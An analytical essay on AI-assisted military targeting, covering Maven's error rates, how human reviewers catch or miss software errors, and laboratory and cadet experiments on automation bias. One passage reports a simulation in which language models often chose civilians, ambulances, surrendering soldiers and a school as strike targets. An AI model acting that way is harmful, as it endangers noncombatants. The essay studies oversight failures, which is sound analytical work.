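*Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven's deployment in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, a square about 32 kilometres on a side, or 1,000 square kilometres, would produce 10,000 false detections. By comparison, Kraus reports that the 18th Airborne Corps passed Ukraine at most 267 potential targets in one day with Maven's help. Software filters, people or both must have removed a great many errors between the raw detections and the shared targets. The precision of detections is therefore a poor guide to the precision of the nominations that a commander sees.

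The public record for 2025 and 2026 consists mostly of demonstrations. In the summer of 2025, officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff video in which Maven algorithms sometimes recognised Chinese destroyers. Spray on a drone boat's lens could make the software lose track of a ship. Bateman and Manson report that automatic target recognition on the drones themselves had not been successful.

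A Swedish test in January 2026 went better. Over a snow-covered range, a drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Snow no longer defeats every system, but one successful flight isn't enough to calculate an error rate. Ukraine published more measurable results in September 2026. RBC-Ukraine reports that six of seven companies passed a trial in which a drone had to lock onto a moving ground target from more than 500 metres and hit it without a pilot in at least two of three attempts. The trial did not test whether a target should be attacked in the first place.

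The US Army has been training its own recognition models on varied environments so that they can find camouflaged targets in poor conditions. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* describes a planned flight test in Arizona but gives no accuracy figure. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2024, so Maven's 60% score may be out of date, but there appears to be no newer public figure.

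### Recognising an object and judging its use

All of these scores concern what an object looks like. The law also requires judging whether a person is a fighter, or whether a building is in military use at the time of the attack. For a tank, recognition nearly settles the legal question, since a tank is a military object wherever it stands. But software can correctly identify a house and its coordinates without showing whether the house is in military use, so the house can still be a wrong target.

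In the formula, precision is the chance that the software recognises the object correctly multiplied by the chance that the judgment about its use is also correct. If each is 90%, precision is 81% and 190 of 1,000 nominations are wrong. Improving recognition to 99% cuts recognition errors tenfold, but if the judgment about use stays at 90%, precision rises only to about 89% and wrong nominations fall by less than half, to 109.

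Early Maven work ran into this problem. According to Manson in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), the programme wanted to distinguish men, women and children, but Microsoft, one of the suppliers, found subclasses too difficult and reduced its categories to people and vehicles. Experienced human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, a difference of perhaps three pixels. Manson cautions that the case does not represent today's algorithms. It still shows that a model can become more reliable when its task is made easier, since software that labels everyone "person" will rarely be wrong.

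The newest evidence on judging status comes from general-purpose language models. The Azerbaijani news site Minval reports that Vals AI, an American company that tests models, gave leading American and Chinese systems simulated missions with drone and satellite images. The models often selected civilians, ambulances, wounded soldiers and soldiers who were surrendering. In one scenario the commercial model Claude Opus 5.5 chose a school in the Iranian town of Minab in 70% of runs. This is a second-hand account of a simulation, with no comparison to human analysts given the same images. The models' task also differed from the Pentagon's use of language models in Maven, where, according to Manson, computer vision finds the targets and language models speed up the work around them. The account is therefore weak evidence about fielded systems, but it gives no reason to think that machines have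 improved as fast at judging status as at recognizing objects.

### Errors that people and software share

The catch rate in the formula is the share of this system's errors that reviewers reject. Testing analysts on random images does not measure it. Analysts who read 84% of images correctly may catch far fewer than 84% of the software's mistakes, because a blurred picture that misled the software is likely to mislead them too.

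Extra reviewers run into the same difficulty. If two people each catch 60% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, 40% of 40%, or 16 of 100 wrong nominations, get through. If both read the same out-of-date file, the second may catch nothing the first missed, which would let 40 through. The stages of review in the chain of command described earlier work as separate checks only to the extent that someone along it looks at different evidence.

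Shared errors can also lower the catch rate even when reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose that 90 of the 100 wrong nominations in the first worked example are misread images, which reviewers can spot by looking at the picture, and 10 come from files that were once correct but are now out of date. Reviewers catch two thirds of the misread images and none of the errors from outdated files, so the catch rate is 60%. Better software then leaves 3 misread images and 7 errors from outdated files. Reviewers still catch two thirds of the misread images, but that is now 2 of 10 errors, so the catch rate falls to 20%.

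These figures match those in the table, even though the reviewers are not complacent. A military could save at most one more building by training its reviewers to look harder at the image. To catch the other seven errors, reviewers would need information that is not in the file, such as new imagery or the knowledge of someone familiar with the street. Laboratory studies mostly give reviewers the information they need to spot an error, so they can show whether attention weakens but will miss a decline caused by missing information.

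Software can make shared errors harder to see by multiplying the apparent evidence. Andrew Moore, the first AI adviser to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has described someone who suspects a house because a black pickup is parked nearby and asks an AI system for supporting evidence. The system could return 15,000 supporting items in seconds, and the house could still be the wrong one. The account comes from Iran's state-linked Young Journalists Club, which has an interest in publicizing American targeting errors, but its comment that the items may all derive from one original source is sound. Two reports that are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong about 1% of the time if they are independent, but 10% of the time if one is copied from the other.

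No published study appears to have measured how far the errors of analysts and targeting software overlap. The best case for combining the two comes from anecdotes in which their errors differ. Maven's early mistakes, such as taking trees and rocks for people and buildings, were ones a person would spot at once. Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) recounts how an analyst watching for a planned American drone strike took 40 seconds to notice that a shepherd had walked into view. The crew called off the strike in time. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the man in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Used live, the software could have given the crew an earlier reason to stop. A reviewer who only approves or rejects nominations gets no such warning unless the system also searches for people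 who should not be there.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts each wrong approval as one, whether the bomb hits an empty shed or a full apartment block. Eight wrong approvals could therefore kill more people than 40, particularly if the errors that remain after the software improves involve occupied buildings more often than open ground. According to Hendrix, Manson's sources told her they accept more risk at sea, where a miss hits water, than in cities, where it hits civilians. A fuller model would multiply the number of errors of each kind by the expected harm per error, using uncertain estimates of collateral damage.

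The formula also leaves out targets that the system never nominates and civilians that it fails to detect. A launcher the software misses can go on firing, and raising the confidence threshold to improve precision will usually make the software miss more launchers. A strike on a correctly identified launcher may kill undetected civilians beside it, but the nomination still counts as correct.

Finally, the formula compares two versions of the software, but the alternative may be no software. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians without any help from Maven. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team later claimed they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner, but nobody can test this. People choosing targets by hand make mistakes too, but they choose fewer targets. A staff that found 200 buildings without software, with 10% of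 them wrong and a 60% catch rate, would approve 8 wrong ones, as many as it would approve from the better software's list of 1,000. Whether the software saves lives then depends on whether the army would have attacked the other 800 buildings anyway, with worse information, or left them alone.

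## Laboratory studies of people monitoring reliable automation

The fall in catch rate from 60% to 20% in the worked examples is invented. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments to test whether people who supervise a machine catch a smaller share of its errors when it makes fewer of them. They usually do, but the drop is often modest and depends on how hard the check is and what else people have to do. Some studies find no drop.

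### Constant reliability and other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed than those with the alternating one.

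People were worse at noticing the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it changed. Some people in the constant condition worked with automation that was consistently poor, so high reliability can't explain why they stopped noticing. The precision of a real targeting system drifts with terrain and season, which might keep reviewers alert, but only if they notice the drift. Reviewers who rarely hear about mistakes may experience even an erratic system as steady.

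The experimenters also tested people whose only task was monitoring. These people caught failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. An analyst with one nomination on the screen and no other duties seems more like these people than like the busy pilots.

How well people monitor automation may depend on how easy its failures are to see. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), the review that Kahn and colleagues cite for its finding on constantly accurate aids, found automation bias in single tasks too, typically where people had to diagnose a problem and checking the machine's advice was complex. Someone can check a gauge at a glance, but finding out whether a shed holds rocket launchers may take hours. However, few of the studies in the review reported a statistical test against people working without the machine. That comparison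 is needed to show how many errors the advice caused, because an analyst who accepts the label "weapons store" might have misread the image without it.

Experiments that vary the automation's reliability are more relevant to the question about better software. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire on complacency, summarises one in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand. Some of the loss therefore comes from having automation at all, and an army that already uses poor software already has that part of the loss.

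*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* recorded how often roughly 190 people rejected wrong advice, the closest match to a reviewer's catch rate. Overall, the system's reliability had no statistically significant effect on how often they did so (p = 0.11). But among people whose system disclosed more about its advice, those with the more reliable version rejected fewer wrong recommendations, by 0.43 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. People with the more reliable system also accepted correct advice more often (93% versus 88%).

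As software develops, designers can give it more of the job as well as make it more accurate. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments on the degree of automation. This is how much of the work the machine does, from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action. Higher degrees improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. The harm was most likely where the machine moved from analysing information to selecting an action. Software that draws boxes around trucks analyses information, while software that nominates a shed for attack arguably selects an action. If an army moves from the first to the second, its operators could catch a smaller share of the software's errors, even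 if accuracy stays the same.

### Errors that become rare

In the prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In the classic demonstration, by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, volunteers working without machine advice searched pictures resembling X-rayed luggage for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, about 16% when one in ten did, and about 30% when one in a hundred did.

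For a reviewer looking for wrong nominations, an older system with 90% precision matches Wolfe's one-in-ten condition, and a newer one with 99% precision matches his one-in-a-hundred condition. If his miss rates carried over, reviewers of 1,000 nominations from each system would approve 16 of the 100 wrong buildings from the older system and 3 of the 10 from the newer one. With the newer system, they would miss nearly twice the share of wrong buildings but approve about 80% fewer wrong buildings overall.

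A recent replication suggests that the miss rate can start much higher than the one Wolfe reported. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label images to train AI systems, and found that they missed a smaller share of targets in blocks where targets were more common. The paper also compared individual judgments with the combined judgments of three, five or seven people. Combining judgments usually reduced errors, but in one study, where only 10% of images contained a target, misses increased with group size.

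A panel that decides by majority vote may be worse than a single reviewer at catching rare errors when the average person misses more than half of them. If each person independently misses 60%, a panel of three misses 65% and a panel of seven misses 71%. If any one person can stop the process, a panel of seven misses only 3%, because an error gets through only when all seven miss it. Mistakes that reviewers share would raise that figure.

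### Better AI and the effort of checking

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* offers an economic explanation for weaker checking and an experiment to test it. In the model, a person can accept the machine's advice or make the effort to find the right answer. If that effort is worth a tenth as much as a correct decision, the person checks only when the machine's signal leaves more than a 10% chance of error. They make no mistakes with a useless machine, because they check everything, or with a perfect one, because its advice is always right. With a machine in between, they accept cases with, say, an 8% chance of error, so some mistakes get through, and a somewhat better machine can produce worse joint decisions than a poor one.

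The model assumes, for simplicity, that checking always finds the truth. Dell'Acqua notes that if checks were fallible, a perfect machine would beat a useless one, but performance could still dip between the two. The person in the model saves effort sensibly. But in targeting, the reviewer makes the effort while other people suffer most of the harm from a wrong strike, so a level of checking that suits the reviewer can be far too low.

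To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included maths scores, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters had either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and he told those with an AI how accurate it was. They got feedback on the first 12 applications but not on the other 32, and the results come from those 32. The analysis excludes 19 people who failed an attention check.

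| Last 32 applications | No AI | AI 75% accurate | AI 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | about 75.4% | about 74.4% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | about 30 seconds | about 19 seconds |
| AI's advice followed | not applicable | about 53% | about 74% |

The difference in correct decisions between the two AIs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that recruiters did worse with the better AI rests on a different measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence on a ten-point scale. On that scale, the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The difference in time is much clearer, although recruiters in both groups clicked open nearly the same number of sections.

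Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. Besides giving different percentages, the recruiters' instructions described one AI as performing "very well" and the other "well", and this wording may have driven the effect. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. His main objection is that the 85% AI would have scored 85% on its own. Over 32 applications it was right on about 27, while the recruiters who used it were right on about 24. They must therefore have overruled correct advice about three more times than they corrected a mistake.

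The time figures also look less like evidence of inattention when compared with those of the group that had no AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters working alone, and those with the weaker AI spent an extra ten seconds. The weaker AI seems to have increased recruiters' effort, and there is little sign that the better one reduced it. People with the perfect predictor, who had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, still went against it in about 15% of cases. Experienced recruiters gained less from it than inexperienced ones did.

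The experiment does not report how many of the AI's errors each group caught. It supports the claim that people adjust their effort to what they believe about a machine more strongly than the claim that better machines lead to worse decisions.

### Experiments with current AI systems

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm that people often accept wrong output from AI. Few of these experiments vary how reliable the AI is, so they mostly can't show whether people catch a smaller share of errors when the AI is better. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) is an exception. It had 577 participants work with an AI that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and the more errors they saw, the less they used it. This fits the older pattern, but lower use doesn't show that they caught more of the AI's mistakes.

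*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured directly how people respond to wrong advice. It gave them 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and the AI was wrong on 76 of them. People who saw the AI's suggestions adopted 77% of the right ones and 61% of the wrong ones. The questions were hard, though. People who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. A targeting reviewer has an easier job, because they can refuse a bad nomination without finding a better one.

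An even lower figure comes from a 2023 radiology study cited in *The Institutional Window* (2026). Inexperienced readers' ratings were correct 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong.

People can check carefully and still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes contained a defect that produced no visible failure. Participants who missed these silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that turned up no evidence of the defect, and others misread the evidence they found. In targeting, a log showing that an analyst opened the source image could likewise suggest a diligent check even when the analyst missed an error.

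*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors when they read a record of an AI agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence by an international group of experts, finds automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but says its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations of the AI's advice often fail to improve decisions and can encourage misplaced trust, while putting more effort into verifying the advice reduces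 the problem. Because they included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, their review is a better guide to what makes the bias worse than to how common it is.

People also commonly rely too little on automation. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were deceptive with the help of a model that was right 90% of the time. They were right only 76% of the time because they overruled it too often. With a poor model, people scored 57%, slightly better than chance. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate imperfect automation, possibly because they expect it to be flawless and react strongly when it errs. It also cites a rule of thumb that an aid less than about 70–75% reliable may leave people worse off than having no aid.

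A reviewer who distrusts the system and rejects many nominations will catch a fair number of wrong ones by luck. Researchers or armies that count only caught errors would rate this reviewer highly.

### Why people check less

Researchers have proposed several explanations for weaker checking. Each predicts a different pattern when a system becomes more reliable.

| Explanation | Time spent checking | Correct nominations refused | If checking is the only task |
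|---|---|---|---|
| Attention moves to other work | Falls | Falls or stays the same | The decline disappears |
| People need stronger evidence before they object | May not change | Falls | The decline remains |
| People save effort | Falls | Falls or stays the same | The decline remains if checking is laborious |

The flight simulation supports the explanation based on attention, since reliability stopped mattering when people had nothing else to do. But attention can't fully explain the bias, because Lyell and Coiera also found it in single tasks. The prevalence experiments favour the explanation that people change how much evidence they require. In the labelling study, people missed many targets when targets were rare, and often reported targets that weren't there when 90% of images contained one. People who had merely stopped looking would have no reason to report absent targets so often.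 In the study of roughly 190 people, participants accepted correct advice more often from the more reliable system. This also fits a change in required evidence, although saving effort could produce the same result.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants. People labelling data with AI suggestions corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, which is evidence that they were saving effort. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer, so effort was not the only influence.

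Differences in the burden of checking may nevertheless reconcile the flight simulation with the diagnosis studies. In the simulation, people had to look away from the steering to check the gauges. When monitoring was their only task, that burden nearly disappeared. In diagnosis, a check takes a lot of effort even when a person has nothing else to do, because someone has to gather and weigh the evidence. If this is right, relieving reviewers of other duties will help them check clear pictures but will help much less with a nomination that rests on thousands of phone records.

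People don't seem to calculate the trade-off accurately, however. Someone saving effort in a perfectly rational way would not overrule a machine known to be right 99% of the time. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, an experiment published in 2025, the automation's reliability changed from block to block, and people's performance rose and fell with it. But their trust declined both in the group whose automation got better and in the group whose automation got worse.

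A direct test found no evidence that boredom explains why people monitor reliable automation poorly. Researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA expected people's minds to wander more when automation was more reliable, but *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* reports that mind wandering was independent of reliability. With only 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

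Seeing the machine's verdict can also affect people's judgment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports fact-checking experiments in which people saw various combinations of an AI's conclusion, its explanation and the evidence it had found. Those who saw only the evidence and search results did better than unaided people when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Some of the other combinations helped more when the AI was right but did the most harm when it was wrong. People skipping the evidence can't explain all of that harm, since a conclusion can also change how they read the evidence. In AI-assisted targeting, the target nomination is such a conclusion, and reviewers see it before they open the file.

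### What the laboratory leaves out

Participants in these experiments are often students or people recruited online, who may check differently from trained analysts. The earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise found that experience can reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. The stakes are also lower than in targeting, since Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 and no lives depended on their choices. His model implies that people would check more when mistakes have worse consequences for them, so low-stakes experiments may exaggerate over-reliance. That would not hold for an officer who has more to fear from refusing a nomination than from approving one.

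Experimenters also know the right answers, so they can measure how many errors people catch, but their studies leave out errors that closer attention would not reveal, such as those from outdated files. Experiments are also too short to study very rare errors. Each participant has to judge about 1,000 cases to see ten mistakes by a system that is 99% accurate, and 10,000 cases if it is 99.9% accurate. Researchers therefore tend to use systems that fail often, such as Dell'Acqua's AIs, which were wrong 15% or 25% of the time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes the other extreme, systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use and whose operators tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. The laboratory results may apply fairly well to software with the accuracy that the press has reported for Maven's detections. They are a weak guide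 to software that is wrong once in a thousand nominations, and Wolfe's miss rate was still rising when targets became as rare as one in a hundred.

In an exchange with another researcher about the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they think such systems are essentially unpredictable. They would rather build up knowledge by observing complex work itself. Their objection is strongest against using a particular number, such as a 30% miss rate in searching pictures of luggage, to predict performance in a targeting cell, and weaker against the direction of the effect, which appears in tasks as different as watching gauges and searching luggage.

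## Target-identification experiments with AI advice

Some experiments use tasks much closer to targeting than watching gauges or searching luggage. In a 2007 study by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman, 18 participants used a "sensor-to-shooter" simulation to decide quickly which friendly unit should attack which enemy unit. They worked both without help and with four different aids. One aid only organised the information, and the other three recommended pairings with varying firmness. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time.

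When the aids were right, people decided faster than they did alone. When aids that were right 80% of the time gave wrong advice, accuracy fell more if they had recommended a pairning than if they had only organised information. Both kinds of aid hurt performance when they were right only 60% of the time. The result fits what Onnasch and colleagues found about machines that select actions. An analyst can approve a shed that software names as a target without weighing the phone records, but has to weigh them if the software only lays them out. The sample was small, however.

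### Target cueing and soldiers' attention

In target cueing, software marks the place where a target may be. Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, had 16 military personnel search terrain for camouflaged targets while working out their own location. In a 2001 journal article on this work, Yeh and Wickens compared cues that were 100% reliable with cues that were 75% reliable. Cues helped people find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker with the less reliable cues.

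A more reliable cue therefore made people better at finding what the system had marked and worse at noticing anything else. This result, from military participants, is close to Bainbridge's irony. It concerns errors of omission, such as overlooking the bicycles behind the shed, so it is weak evidence about whether a reviewer would reject a wrong nomination.

A mark can also influence how people identify a target. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (2017) tested 28 soldiers in a virtual environment, by day and at night, with and without software that marked human figures. The software helped participants find targets, especially at night. It was more likely to detect one side's soldiers than the other's, and this shifted participants' judgments of who was friendly and who was hostile in the same direction, though by less than would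 have been ideal. An analyst who knows that a model mostly marks launchers may likewise be more inclined to identify a marked object as a launcher, which is reasonable on a military road but dangerous in a city full of trucks.

Other experiments found that people relied too little on automated aids. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues ran three visual detection experiments, published in 2002, with nearly 275 students. Participants rated automated aids above human ones but were more likely to disregard the automated aids. The proposed explanation was again that people expect automation to be flawless.

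In a 2009 experiment by Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands, 24 people used an aid for distinguishing friend from foe, and those who were told how reliable it was adjusted their reliance on it more appropriately. In Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, Jamieson said that such technology "doesn't have to be perfect" and that effort could go into explaining its reliability to soldiers. Before an army could do this for target nominations, it would have to know how reliable they are.

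### Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on AI advice in a military task. The participants were about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. They decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds, in which they could not see all the features clearly.

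After answering, participants received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing. Participants in one of the nine conditions received no advice. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. They think novices distrust AI, people with some exposure rely on it too much, and the most experienced strike a better balance.

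Switching alone cannot establish that, because people also switch when they take good advice. A separate analysis supports their account better. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that went from a wrong answer to a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. However, few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly.

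Many participants also seem not to have learned the task. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers on the five practice images, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who is guessing is no less likely to be right after switching to another guess. People who got every practice image right switched their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

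Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points, while harder images raised it by about 3.5. Difficulty seeing the aircraft seems to have increased participants' reliance on advice more than belief in the adviser's quality did. If the same holds in targeting, reviewers would defer most when their own evidence is poorest.

### West Point cadets and the general public

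Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. A course director emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course and offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. The survey was completed by 236 of the cadets. The comparison group was the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

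The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The two groups had almost the same rate of what Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public.

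The two pairs of figures for wrong advice appear to have different denominators. The 702 members of the public completed 3,510 easier rounds, and four in nine of those, or 1,560, should have come with AI advice. That is close to the 1,592 trials in the published comparison. The same calculation for the cadets gives 524, and the published total is 516. The published totals therefore seem to include every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. The table is based on the assumption that half the advice in each group was wrong, as the random assignment implies.

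| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Trials with wrong advice (estimated) | 796 | 258 |
| Switched to the wrong answer | 143 | 20 |
| As a share of all trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| As a share of trials with wrong advice | 18% | 8% |
| Classed as algorithm aversion | 718 | 229 |
| As a share of all trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| As a share of trials with correct advice | 90% | 89% |

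Dividing by the number of trials with wrong advice gives almost exactly the modelled rates and still leaves a gap between the groups, so 8% and 18% are the better figures for how often people followed wrong AI advice.

The aversion figures are more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as not switching after correct advice. If about 90% of trials with correct advice meet that definition, they probably include trials in which people had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer, but counting people who agreed with the advice as averse to it is a different problem.

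### Estimating reliance from the practice scores

The practice scores, 77% for cadets and 52% for the public, allow a rough correction. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, the cadets would have started with the right answer and then received wrong advice in about 199 trials, and they switched in 20 of them (10%). The public would have done so in about 414 trials and switched in 143 (35%).

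When their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, the cadets would have accepted the advice in 29 of about 59 trials, roughly half. The public would have accepted it in 78 of about 382, or a fifth. On these estimates, cadets were better than the public at both accepting good advice and refusing bad advice. The published finding that the groups were equally averse is probably an artefact of the coding.

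The time limit and partly hidden features probably made first answers less accurate than in practice. If the cadets' accuracy fell to 65%, they would have followed wrong advice 12% of the time and accepted correct advice 32% of the time. They would still do better than the public on both measures.

The study's measure of automation bias also differs from a catch rate because it apparently counts people as having rejected wrong advice if they had already chosen the same wrong answer and kept it. Based again on the practice scores, the cadets would have ended with the wrong answer in about 79 of 258 trials with wrong advice, a catch rate of 69%, compared with about 34% for the public. In 59 of the cadets' 79 errors, the cadet would have been wrong before seeing the advice, so better recognition of aircraft would have prevented more of these errors than greater resistance to the advice.

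Participants in the aircraft experiment also answered before seeing any advice, whereas a targeting reviewer sees the nomination first. The experiment may therefore understate how strongly a nomination influences a reviewer.

### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people rely on AI appropriately. West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, and the cadets scored 0.41 on the index of AI background, against 0.25 for the public. The cadets were enthusiastic about AI, but more of them disagreed than agreed that it is on balance more accurate than people. The public leaned clearly towards agreeing.

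The cadets also responded more than the public to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues connect this to the academy's aim of "justified confidence", meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy. The difference in following wrong advice remained after they adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. They conclude that education may reduce biases that much of the literature on crisis decisions treats as hard to change, but say they cannot prove the cause.

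If education about AI were the cause, people with more AI background should have followed wrong advice less often, but AI background had no detectable effect in the statistical model. The model appears to allow only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found. Practice scores had no detectable effect either, but this does not rule out skill as an explanation. More skilled participants switch answers less readily, but they also start with the right answer more often, so they have more chances to switch away from it after wrong advice. These two effects partly cancel in this measure.

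The groups differed in other ways too. West Point selects its students, and the cadets who took part were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited, who may have been more interested or diligent than the rest. The public participants came from nine countries. They scored 52% after practising with feedback, which may partly be because many of them were not trying very hard.

Members of the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the cadets had probably seen many more plausible AI answers turn out wrong than the public had. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft has not changed and that the average person still knows little about AI. But the experiment measures willingness to accept advice from AI, which could have changed even if identifying aircraft has not. A comparison group surveyed in 2025 would have shown whether it had.

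The cadets' response to the description also has a drawback. In this experiment, the adviser described as extensively tested was right no more often than the one described as untested. Participants could not know this, so it was sensible for the cadets to trust the description. But officers with the same habit would check less carefully after hearing that a system had passed its tests, even if it had since been moved to terrain where it performed badly.

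The cadets followed wrong AI advice only 20 times in the easier rounds. Each cadet received wrong advice about once on average in those rounds, and the survey typically took 12 minutes.

### Why these experiments do not test Bainbridge's claim

Bainbridge's claim concerns people who have worked for a long time with a machine that is nearly always right. But the advice in the aircraft experiments was right half the time, well below the 70% rule of thumb mentioned earlier, and nobody used it for more than ten rounds. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) cautions that the 70% figure is an average over very different studies and needs checking before anyone applies it to identifying battlefield vehicles. A participant who knew how the experiment worked, and who was better than chance at recognising aircraft, would have ignored the advice.

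The cadets' results show that young people with military training resist unreliable advice better than comparable members of the public. They do not show whether the same cadets would still check advice carefully after six months with software that was right 99% of the time. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants had no chance to act when no advice came.

There is even less evidence from serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko in the US military that used a conjoint design, in which people compare hypothetical options with varying features. This design can show which systems people say they would trust, but not whether they would catch a system's errors. Kahn and colleagues recommend testing non-commissioned officers and mid- to late-career officers next. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have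 measured how many of a targeting system's errors serving officers catch.

### An experiment that would test it

A direct test would randomly assign serving imagery analysts to software with 90% or 99% precision and have a third group judge the same buildings without software. The researchers would use old cases in which later evidence had established what each building was. Each analyst would review 1,000 cases over several weeks alongside other duties, with no more feedback than they get in real operations. Analysts using the 90% software would see about 100 wrong nominations, and those using the 99% software about 10.

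Afterwards, without warning, every analyst would receive one more case in which the software was wrong, drawn from a common pool. The groups would then face errors of equal difficulty, so any difference in how often they caught them would come from their experience with the software. Wickens and colleagues used a similar idea to study how people responded to an automated aid's first failure after a run of correct performance.

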